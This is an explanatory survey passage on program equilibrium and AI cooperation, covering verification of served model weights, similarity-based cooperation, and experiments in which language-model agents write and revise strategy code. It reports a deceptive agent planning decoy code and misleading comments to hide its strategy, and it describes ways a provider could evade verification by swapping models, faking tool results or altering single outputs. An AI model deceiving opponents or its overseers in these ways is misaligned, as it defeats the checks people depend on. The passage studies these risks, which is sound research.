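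The outcomes of DupocBot's games against DBot and EBot depend on whether DupocBot can prove within its limit that a search fails, which is an unsolved question. The results above assume that it can't. If it can, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation at full transparency, instead of all of them. The single thresholds under partial transparency also disappear. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria appear in some ranges of low transparency, vanish and then return. Populations reach full cooperation at high transparency under either assumption, but figures such as 0.48 shouldn't be taken as general facts about how much AI agents need to know.

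### Players whose plans leak

Cooperation may require much less than a readable program if a plan to defect might leak. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Suing gains a firm *r*, and being sued costs it *p*. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and believes that if it plans to sue, the other firm will find out with probability ε and sue in return.

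If the other firm otherwise wouldn't sue, a firm that sues gains *r* − ε*p* on average and one that holds back gets 0, so a firm should hold back if ε*p* is greater than *r*. For example, if a firm gains 1 by suing and loses 10 by being sued, it should hold back when the probability of a leak is above 10%. The leak has to come early enough for the other firm to change its decision.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, add uncertainty about what the other player intends. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3. Suppose Alice thinks Bob will cooperate with probability *e*, and that he would notice a change of plan on her part with probability *d* and defect. Her expected payoffs are:

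- cooperating: 3*e* − 1
- switching to defection: 3*e*(1 − *d*)

Cooperating is better if *de* is above 1/3. If Alice is sure that Bob intends to cooperate, he needs to notice only a little more than a third of the time. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that he will cooperate, he has to notice about 42% of the time.

Halpern and Pass note that program equilibrium assumes everyone knows everyone's program. Their own theory requires only that players have beliefs about how others would react, and these beliefs may be false. The theory could therefore explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where their choices can't leak. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring expectations from everyday life into the laboratory, and cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. The model also fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit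 is larger or the cost is lower.

But the theory is less useful as advice. A player who learns that nothing leaks no longer has a reason to cooperate. And if players can hold any belief about how others would react, the theory rules out a strategy only when its best result is worse than another strategy's worst. Defecting can yield as little as 0 and cooperating as much as 2, so the theory permits both.

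### Choosing what to reveal

Players can also choose what others learn about them. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example in which player A moves before player B and always picks the move with the best guaranteed payoff. If B reveals nothing, A moves right and B gets 2. If B truthfully commits to a particular reply to the left move, A moves left and B gets 3.

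Private information is harder to handle. Under a range of conditions, players who can prove facts about themselves end up revealing everything, because others take silence as a bad sign. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case in which this fails. Country 1 offers to split a disputed territory with country 2, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know how strong country 2's army is. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it will make an offer that a strong country 2 would refuse, and they will fight if country 2 is in fact strong.

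Country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would launch a sneak attack if it knew the weak point, but not otherwise, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out and fights a war that both sides would rather avoid.

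Country 2 can solve this by submitting a program that reveals its information only if country 1's program is committed to a fair split and no sneak attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's holds for such games. Anyone who deviates is punished and doesn't learn the others' secrets, which might help them withstand the punishment.

Their proof uses devices that recognise one another exactly, so they also give a version that works by simulation and extends Oesterheld's program. If the probability of cooperating without looking is 0.01, a player can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game by deviating.

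### Is the code that was read the code that runs?

These results assume that the program a player reads is the one that acts. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge the further obstacle of showing the other side that the shared code governs one's behaviour. If Bob can show Alice one program and run another, she cannot detect his deviation however carefully she reads.

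Anyone who uses an AI model through a company's servers has this problem. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists changes that a customer can't see. The company might run a smaller model, store the weights less precisely than advertised, change the hidden instructions that accompany each request or cut back on the model's reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) add that a company can invent the results of the tools an AI agent uses, and so steer what the agent does next. An agent's policy depends on all of these things, so checking its weights alone isn't enough.

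One fast check is hardware attestation, in which a security chip records what software a machine has loaded and signs the record. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published what they called an early sketch of such a scheme in June 2025. The chip measures every stage of start-up, and a separate server releases keys only if the measurements match. But as Song points out, attestation moves the trust to the chip's manufacturer. NVIDIA also says the protection on its H100 chips doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, which is a serious gap when the company under suspicion owns the machine.

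A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the hardware. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short fingerprint that it can't later match to different weights. It then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed weights produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the weights.

Proofs take a lot of computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proofs use a kind of exact arithmetic that AI chips weren't built for, and have to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).

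Newer systems are much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of that length. It is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

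Making the computation exact also changes the policy. Ordinary AI arithmetic rounds differently on different hardware, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. This version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. The two versions scored almost the same on standard tests, at least for the two models Solberg compared, but someone who has studied the original hasn't studied quite the policy the proof covers.

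Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, does hide the weights. It handled a model with 400 billion parameters at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip. But by default, each proof checks only one token, and the system doesn't check how the company drew its random choices.

That omission would matter in a game. If a model defects 1% of the time, a company that can secretly rerun it until it defects needs about a hundred attempts on average. The answer the company sends will still have come from the right weights. Sable prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a value that the customer supplies.

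### Cheaper checks

The company can save money by proving only part of the calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), it commits to all the intermediate results and then proves a few stages chosen at random. In a test on a small model, proving five random stages out of 45, plus the first and last, cost 22% as much as proving everything. But if one of the 45 was wrong, the chance of catching it was only 11%.

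Other methods give up cryptographic certainty. On a 7-billion-parameter model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports taking 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a calculation that took zkLLM 388 seconds to prove. Its method relies on assumptions about how well different calculations can be told apart. The method in *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds about 1% to the running time of a 13-billion-parameter model.

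Song's system also checks random samples, and lets the company run its model in the usual way. With the default settings, a company can get just under half of the calculation wrong, or change just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, which makes each proof about 6.6 times as much work.

A limit of one half suits Song's purpose of catching companies that save money by running a cheaper model, because that substitution makes nearly the whole calculation wrong. But an agent's move in a game may be a single word. Song explicitly doesn't guarantee catching small changes to the output, so a company could run the right model in full and then change "cooperate" to "defect".

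If the weights and instructions stay hidden, even a perfect proof of this kind shows Alice only that the same policy is answering each time, not what that policy is. Past behaviour becomes better evidence, because Bob can't replace the model after it has earned a good reputation. But Alice still can't prove what the model will do next, which a reader like DupocBot needs to do.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a way for agents to read each other without publishing their code. Each agent puts a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can inspect one another but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only the actions and information that the agents' commitments allow, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. Each agent would still need evidence that the other's copy matches the agent outside the box.

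## What happens when the policies are neural networks?

The methods that work for short programs don't work well for neural networks, whose policies are stored in their weights. Two networks trained separately will almost never have identical weights, so a network that cooperated only with its exact copy would defect against nearly every other network. Even two networks that always behave alike can have different weights, for example if they differ only in the order of their internal units. Proving what a large network will do is mostly infeasible.

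One network could instead take the other's weights as input and learn how to use them. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out that if two networks read each other, at least one has to take in a network at least as large as itself, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. Its authors knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to do this.

Learning adds a further problem because each player's best policy depends on the other's, and both policies keep changing. A learner's knowledge of its opponent may therefore be out of date.

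### Learning to predict each other

An early experiment avoided the problem of size by using very small policies. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, gave each of two agents a policy made of four probabilities:

- how often it predicts the other's move before choosing its own (at most 99.9% of the time)
- how often it cooperates if it makes no prediction
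- how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation
- how often it cooperates after predicting defection

In each of 1,000 rounds, the agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma once and then adjusted their probabilities. Each agent's payoff was 30 if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 40 and the other got 0. The possible policies include one very similar to Oesterheld's simulation-based program, which almost always predicts its opponent's move and copies it.

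Agents that followed the gradient of their own payoff always learned to defect. Their gradient included the effect of being read, which is enough to find the best policy in Newcomb's problem. But at the start, each agent cooperated about half the time regardless of what it predicted, so being read made no difference and defecting gave a higher payoff.

Hutter then started the agents close to the cooperative program. They cooperated at first, but cooperation began to break down after a few hundred rounds. If two agents copy each other and occasionally defect by accident, each accident can set off a chain of retaliation. An agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, so both agents gradually stopped predicting. Once an agent no longer responds to what it predicts, the other gains by defecting.

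The agents learned to cooperate when each took account of the other's learning. Hutter used two methods for this, including LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"). A LOLA agent estimates how its opponent will adjust next and how its own policy affects that adjustment. It can then discover that rewarding cooperation teaches the other agent to cooperate. In 100 runs, pairs of LOLA agents ended with average payoffs of about 29, compared with 30 for mutual cooperation.

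This worked less well in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. A LOLA agent can teach its opponent to swerve by always going straight. If both try this, they can crash, which is the worst outcome for both.

### Cooperating with similar policies

The players may not need to read each other's weights. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each policy receives only a single number, perhaps from a trusted mediator, that measures how different the two policies are. Duclaux and colleagues observe that deployed agents may know little about each other beyond the fact that they belong to the same model family or company.

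Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a threshold for their agent. Each agent observes the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. It cooperates if the observed value is no greater than its own threshold.

If both agents submit a threshold of 1, the true difference is 0 and the error never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 3, so each gets 2.

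Now suppose Alice lowers her threshold to 1 − *x*, where *x* is at most ½. The true difference becomes *x*, which affects both agents:

- Alice's agent cooperates if *x* plus its error is at most 1 − *x*, which has probability 1 − 2*x*.
- Bob's agent cooperates if *x* plus its error is at most 1, which has probability 1 − *x*.

Alice saves 2*x* by cooperating less often, but loses 3*x* because Bob's agent also cooperates less. Her payoff falls to 2 − *x*. Lowering the threshold further doesn't help, since her agent already never cooperates at *x* = ½. Raising it makes Bob's agent defect more often and saves her nothing. A threshold of 1 for both players is therefore an equilibrium.

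Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, and at a threshold of 0.3 both agents cooperate only 30% of the time. Thresholds of 0 or below give mutual defection.

The distribution of the error also matters. If it is a bell curve and cooperating gives the other player only 2, players using such threshold policies cooperate at most half the time in any equilibrium. This is because their shared threshold can't be above the peak of the curve, and half of all errors are larger than the value at the peak.

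The paper proves a folk theorem for this setting. With a suitable measure of difference, players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least their threat point, just as they can with full access to each other's code. The measure can be a single bit, which is 0 if both players submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. The mediator then makes the comparison that the copy-matching program would make, and the agents only have to act on the result.

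More natural measures rule out many unfair outcomes. The paper considers symmetric games in which each payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two players' actions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma here. It assumes that the measure treats the players alike, is lowest for copies, and gives little information about policies that are very different. Under these assumptions, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium unless another equilibrium is better for both. If Bob's payoff were higher than Alice's, she could gain by submitting a copy of his policy. This rules out outcomes that ordinary program games allow, such as Alice always cooperating while Bob cooperates only 60% of the time.

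### Training networks to use the signal

To test whether networks could find such equilibria, the researchers made cooperation hard to learn. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a network receives random inputs and produces an output for each. One complicated function counts as full cooperation and another as full defection, and a network's payoff depends on how close both players' outputs are to those of each function. Full cooperation by both gives each player a payoff of −1, and full defection by both gives each −5. The networks also see a noisy measure of how much their outputs differ on average.

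The two networks took turns training, each improving its payoff while the other stayed fixed. All 26 runs that started from random networks ended near mutual defection. If Bob's network doesn't reward similarity, Alice's best response is to defect, so training doesn't push either network to start rewarding similarity.

The researchers then added an earlier stage of training, in which each network learned to do well against both a copy of itself and a randomly generated network. In this game, that means cooperating with the copy and defecting against the random network. After this, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative outcome. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs typically differed by only about 0.04, in line with the theorem about equal payoffs.

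The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparation, then partly unlearned to cooperate while training against each other. The paper also warns that learning to tell copies from random networks may not prepare a network for a trained opponent that is similar enough to pass as a copy but still defects.

### How strongly must one policy respond to the other?

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, calculate when learning will lead to cooperation in a simpler model. Alice picks a number *x* and Bob a number *y*. Their probabilities of cooperating are

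- Alice: *p* = σ(*x* + γ*y*)
- Bob: *q* = σ(*y* + γ*x*)

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ sets how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, neither player responds to the other.

With the usual payoffs, Alice earns 3*q* − *p* on average. When the input to σ rises, the probability rises at a rate equal to itself times one minus itself. So if Alice increases *x* slightly, her payoff changes at the rate

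3γ*q*(1 − *q*) − *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is what she gains because Bob cooperates more, and the second is what she loses by cooperating more herself. If both players are equally likely to cooperate, the rate is positive exactly when γ is above 1/3. Two selfish learners that start out alike will therefore both move towards cooperation if γ is above 1/3 and towards defection if it is below.

In other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold depends on how much the players already cooperate. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, the threshold is 3/7 when both players cooperate half the time. It falls to 1/4 near mutual defection and rises to 2/3 near full cooperation. In simulations of four games that started near the halfway point, learning switched direction close to the coupling Todorov and colleagues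 had calculated.

Moving towards cooperation doesn't guarantee that cooperation is an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues limit the numbers players can choose to between −5 and 5. At a coupling of 0.7, a player could gain about 1 by leaving the cooperative corner, where both choose 5. If Alice switches to −5, she cooperates 18% of the time, while Bob still cooperates 82% of the time. At a coupling of 1.5, the cooperative corner is an equilibrium, and the same switch would leave Alice cooperating 92% of the time and Bob 8%.

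That last result depends on strong assumptions in the model. At a coupling of 1.5, each player's number affects the other player's behaviour more than it affects their own, and when Bob chooses 5, Alice cooperates at least 92% of the time whatever number she chooses. In an ordinary program game, she could submit a program that always defects.

Todorov and colleagues partly relax this assumption by letting small networks learn how strongly to respond to each number. Networks that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached the cooperative outcome, but those that started by ignoring both numbers did not reliably find it, much like the networks that had to discover similarity-based cooperation without preparation.

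### Writing policies as code again

Another way around the difficulty is to have a neural network write a readable program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* represents each policy as source code and uses a large language model to read the opponent's code and write a policy in response.

The players take turns training. In each turn, the model writes a program, plays it against the opponent's fixed program and revises it. Feedback comes from the payoffs and from tests of whether the code runs, and the model receives it as written criticism rather than as changes to its weights.

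The paper reports that this method solved several standard coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a grid world where agents must cooperate to collect food. Agents in these tasks have mostly the same goals, so success doesn't show that the method would sustain cooperation when each player has an incentive to defect. Hutter's gradient learners and the unprepared networks also improved their responses to an opponent they treated as fixed, and they ended up defecting. A language model might do better by recognising that the other program rewards cooperation, but someone would first have to write such a program.

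The language model also interprets code only approximately. It can handle code that no proof search could, but it may predict a program's behaviour incorrectly, and a clever opponent could write code that makes such errors more likely.

### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent may also be able to cooperate with a similar opponent without receiving any signal about it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent. When the agent considers an action, it gives more weight to universes in which it would take that action. If the opponent runs similar code in many of those universes, the agent also changes its prediction of what the opponent will do.

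As a simplified case, suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks there is a probability *s* that its opponent will make the same choice as it does, and that otherwise its own choice is no evidence about the opponent's. Cooperating then raises the probability it gives to the opponent's cooperation by *s*. This adds 3*s* to its expected payoff, while cooperating itself subtracts 1, so the agent should cooperate if *s* is above 1/3. This is the same threshold as for the coupling γ, although here Alice's choice doesn't change Bob's.

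Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent needn't be told to expect such similarity. Their agents start with a prior that favours universes with short descriptions, and a universe has a shorter description if two agents in it share code. The researchers prove that under any prior of this kind, an agent's beliefs about its own policy and its surroundings are connected. The theorem doesn't show that the connection is strong enough to support cooperation in a particular game.

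They define two kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents take the true similarities into account. Two identical agents can cooperate in an embedded equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which they can't do in a Nash equilibrium.

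The idealised agents come to play an approximate subjective equilibrium if they give some probability to the universe they are in. This condition is hard to meet because that universe contains other agents that are reasoning about them. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents can meet it, but only with access to an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle.

A subjective equilibrium also guarantees little. An agent might believe that departing from its usual policy would reveal that it lived in a terrible universe. It would then never depart from the policy, so it would never discover its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind can make any policy that doesn't randomise look best.

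### Is resemblance a reason to cooperate?

A causal decision theorist will object that an agent doesn't control another agent by resembling it. On this view, two copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma should still defect, because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning treats an action as an intervention from outside the system, which is appropriate for an agent that is separate from what it is modelling. But an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe it is predicting, so its action is not an outside intervention. They argue that an agent that ignores what its choice implies about similar agents will predict those agents less accurately and get less reward.

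The causal theorist can accept all of this about prediction and still deny that evidence that another agent will cooperate is a reason to cooperate. More accurate prediction doesn't settle that disagreement. Meulemans and colleagues also have a practical reason for their choice, which is that today's foundation models, the large models behind most AI agents, learn what tends to follow what, and it is hard to make them reason about interventions instead. This may help predict how such models will behave, but it doesn't show that the models would be right.

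Their approach does avoid functional decision theory's problem with logically impossible outputs, because the agent is uncertain which program it is running.

The objection does not apply to similarity-based cooperation, because the players there are the people who submit the policies. When Alice lowers her threshold, she changes the number that Bob's agent receives, which makes it defect more often. A causal theorist can recommend keeping the higher threshold for that reason alone.

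### A test with small networks

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), members of the same Google team, tested a practical version of the self-predicting agent. They trained small networks to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. To choose a move, an agent simulated the next 15 rounds with its network and favoured actions that led to higher rewards.

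Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed policies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced, so they learned to work it out during the game and adapt. Agents trained on this mixture came to cooperate with each other.

Weis and colleagues trace this to extortion. An agent that adapts to its opponent is easy to exploit, because the opponent can defect some of the time and still make cooperation the agent's best reply. When two agents both tried this, they pushed each other towards cooperation.

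Information about the opponent made the outcome worse. In one variant, the researchers told each agent at the start whether its opponent was another learner or a fixed policy, and gave it the exact probabilities of any fixed policy. The agents no longer needed to adapt during the game, and they ended up defecting against each other. Agents that trained only against other learners also ended up defecting against each other.

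These results don't show that agents cooperate because they expect similar agents to act alike. The game was repeated, so an agent could benefit from cooperating if that led the other to cooperate later. An ordinary reinforcement learner that didn't predict its own actions also learned to cooperate when trained on the same mixture. Weis and colleagues expect their findings to extend to foundation models, which already adapt to their input and are trained on varied data, but the networks in these experiments had a memory of 128 numbers.

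## What do language models do when they can read each other's strategies?

A player who reads an opponent's program has to work out what it will do. Most of the theory covers short programs that experts have already analysed, but a real opponent can submit any program. Programmers in a 2013 tournament tried to write code that could interpret unfamiliar code, years before language models could help.

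### Tournaments for hand-written programs

In the 2013 tournament, every program played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other entry. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random, and the winner defected about 80% of the time.

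The ranking depended a lot on luck. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, and only 3 points separated first place from third. When a commenter ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, the winner dropped to third, and the other two random programs came sixth and seventh.

But the new leaders provided little evidence that analysing an opponent's code helps. The first cooperated only with programs that always cooperate. Against all others, it waited nine seconds and then defected, so opponents that ran its code to predict its move risked running out of time. The runner-up's author intended it to check that its opponent could reproduce its own code and then copy the opponent's move. The author expected many games to end in mutual cooperation, but the program defected in every game of the original tournament.

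Some entrants judged opponents by crude signs. One program, which came last, cooperated with an opponent because the opponent's code contained the word "quine". It also cooperated with programs whose code contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread", including one that always defected.

The organiser of the next tournament hid the source code. *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* describes matches of 100 rounds in which programs could inspect their opponents only by simulating them before each move. The organiser conceded that this format wasn't really a test of program equilibrium. The two joint winners used simulation to check whether an opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. A 500-line program that sorted its opponents into types did not get past the first stage. Tit for tat would probably have done about as well as the winners,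 because the matches were long enough for programs to respond to each other's moves.

### Can a model tell what a program will do?

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models are better at reading such programs. Its test, SPARC, uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which come from a public library and average 76 lines of code. A model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

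A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, so there are two harder versions of the test. The masked version removes the comments and gives each strategy a meaningless name. The obfuscated version replaces every other name in the code as well. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
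| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models lost little accuracy without the original variable names, so they were probably following the logic of the code. They may still have recognised some strategies from their training data, because renaming variables leaves a program's structure unchanged.

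Models did worse on the 85 strategies that use randomness, but some of those errors may be unavoidable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner determined the correct answer by running each strategy for ten rounds. A strategy that defects at random 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of cooperating in all ten, and a reader can't know in advance whether it will.

SPARC also doesn't distinguish a program that always cooperates from one that plays tit for tat. It counts both as cooperative, but in a program game a player can safely exploit only the first. To tell them apart, a model would have to predict how each responds to defection. SPARC's strategies were not written to mislead a reader, either.

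The scores are also out of date. By November 2026, Claude models had written most of Duclaux and colleagues' computer-checked proofs about twelve programs, which is much harder than answering yes or no.

### Agents that rewrite their programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, write programs for both players. Each agent first described a strategy in words and then turned it into Python. The two programs played a base game for ten rounds, after which each agent could rewrite its own. Each agent in a pair wrote ten programs, and the researchers repeated every pairing ten times.

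Before writing a new program, an agent could see its opponent's previous program and the full history. The new program also received the opponent's current code and could analyse it during play.

One base game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other got nothing. Defecting against a cooperator therefore earned 2 more than cooperating, compared with 1 more under the payoffs used so far.

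The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid that always holds one red and one blue coin. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by collecting only their own colour.

Agents received one of three sets of instructions. Self-interested agents only had to maximise their score. Cooperative agents had to maximise it as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever it helped, and were reminded that the opponent would later see their code.

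Cooperative, self-interested and deceptive agents all generally earned most against cooperative agents. Self-interested and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones to some extent, but the cooperative agents' losses were moderate. Self-interested agents did best in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing. Permission to deceive didn't help much, since deceptive agents did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

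### Feints

Another model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with the opponent's previous one. It judged that cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied their opponents' ideas. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly used feints, which are programs designed mainly to mislead.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always followed a simple, predictable rule. It planned to simulate the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this, it planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

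The program that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print contains neither the decoy nor the comment, and the coding instructions forbade comments. Anyone who reads its last few lines can see that it predicts the opponent's move. GPT-4o saw the agents' private plans as well as their code, while the opponent saw only the code, so GPT-4o may have counted some feints that were in the plans but not in the code.

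### Why the programs stopped reading code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also traced how much each program used its opponent's code during play. This use was highest in the first round of programs and then fell sharply. But the agents still responded to each other. After the first round, GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of responses as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

One likely reason is that a model has no earlier program to study in the first round, so its own program has to do any reading during play. In later rounds, the model can read the opponent's last program itself and write its response in advance. That is easier than writing code that interprets other code, which most of the 2013 entrants had failed to do.

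But using the opponent's previous code also changes the game, because a program based on it can't respond to new code at once, as the programs in a program equilibrium can. It can only respond to defections, as in an ordinary repeated game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents did settle on simple variants of tit for tat, which need no access to code. Their programs for this game became simpler over time, while those for the Coin Game grew more complex until the last round.

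In a separate experiment, researchers tried to avoid the fragility of the copy-matching program by asking DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. In each of ten matches, two agents independently wrote programs that then played 20 rounds against each other. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

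However, the prompt suggested cooperating at the start and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat if the code analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that followed this advice would cooperate in every round without comparing any code, so the result doesn't show that the models had found a reliable test of similarity.

### Which instructions survive?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population to see which type would win in the long run. It began with equal numbers of the three types, and the more successful types spread.

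In the Coin Game, self-interested agents took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, and the starting mixture determined which survived.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but their test is much weaker than the definition, which covers every possible program. The test shows only that a population can resist agents given either of the other two sets of instructions. The labels also describe what the agents were allowed to do, so an agent allowed to deceive could still write tit for tat.

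Cooperation lasted only in the game whose best-known strategies appear throughout the training data. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that tit for tat is easier to program than cooperation on a grid, but their results can't distinguish this from the possibility that Kimi-K2 remembered a good strategy for one game and had to invent one for the other.

All the agents in the population were also copies of one model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) criticises the common practice of using a single set of payoffs to measure a model's cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner spent less than $50 on all their experiments, so repeating them with newer models and other payoffs should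 be cheap.

### Strategies in plain language

A programmer today could submit a program that sends the opponent's code to a language model and acts on the model's summary. Glass (2026) argues in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the code is then unnecessary, because the description of the strategy is what matters. So each strategy in the game is a short document in plain language.

The dictator receives 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all, while the recipient has no choice to make. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategy documents and decides what the dictator's document implies for this recipient. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself.

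Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A player who ends with *v* units gets a payoff of ln(1 + *v*), which is 4.11 for 60 units and 3.43 for 30. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much. When two players each take a turn as dictator, the combined payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Nine strategies took part:

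| Strategy | Rule | Takes from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | share if the recipient would share with Mirror | Selfish | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | take from selfish strategies and overly generous ones | Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability, Intelligence, Generous, Selfish | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | treat the recipient as it would treat Generous | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 57.7 |
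| Conditional cooperator | share with strategies that reciprocate | Generous, Selfish | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | share with strategies that seem kind or cooperative | Selfish | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | Selfish | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | share if the recipient's choices depend in a complex way on whom it faces | Generous, Selfish | 52.9 |
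| Generous | always share | nobody | 48.1 |
| Selfish | always take | everybody | 40.4 |

The conditional strategies did best because a strategy gains much more from receiving a share than it loses by giving one. Selfish saves 0.68 each time it takes instead of sharing, but only Generous shares with it. Generous shares with all nine strategies and gets a share from five. Mirror shares with eight and gets a share from the same eight, more than any other strategy receives.

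All but the top three of the nine strategies are weakly dominated, meaning that some other strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

The ranking at the top depends on which strategies took part. Cooperation coalition shares with five fewer strategies than Mirror, which saves it 3.38, but Chivalry takes from it, so it loses one share worth 3.43. Without Chivalry, Cooperation coalition would have won easily.

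Glass acknowledges that such results hold only for a given set of strategies, since no strategy is best against every possible opponent. Seven of the nine documents here were conditional, so conditional strategies had many partners that were also conditional.

Mutual taking is still an equilibrium, as mutual defection is in other program games. But Glass argues that players don't know what the others will submit. A player who thinks any of the nine strategies could appear should never choose Selfish, because Cooperation coalition does at least as well against all of them and better against some.

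### Punishing or protecting the generous

When there are no selfish strategies, Generous does as well as strategies that share conditionally, so it can become more common, which makes selfishness profitable again. Cooperation coalition prevents this by taking from Generous. Chivalry instead penalises exploitation by taking from any strategy that would exploit Generous.

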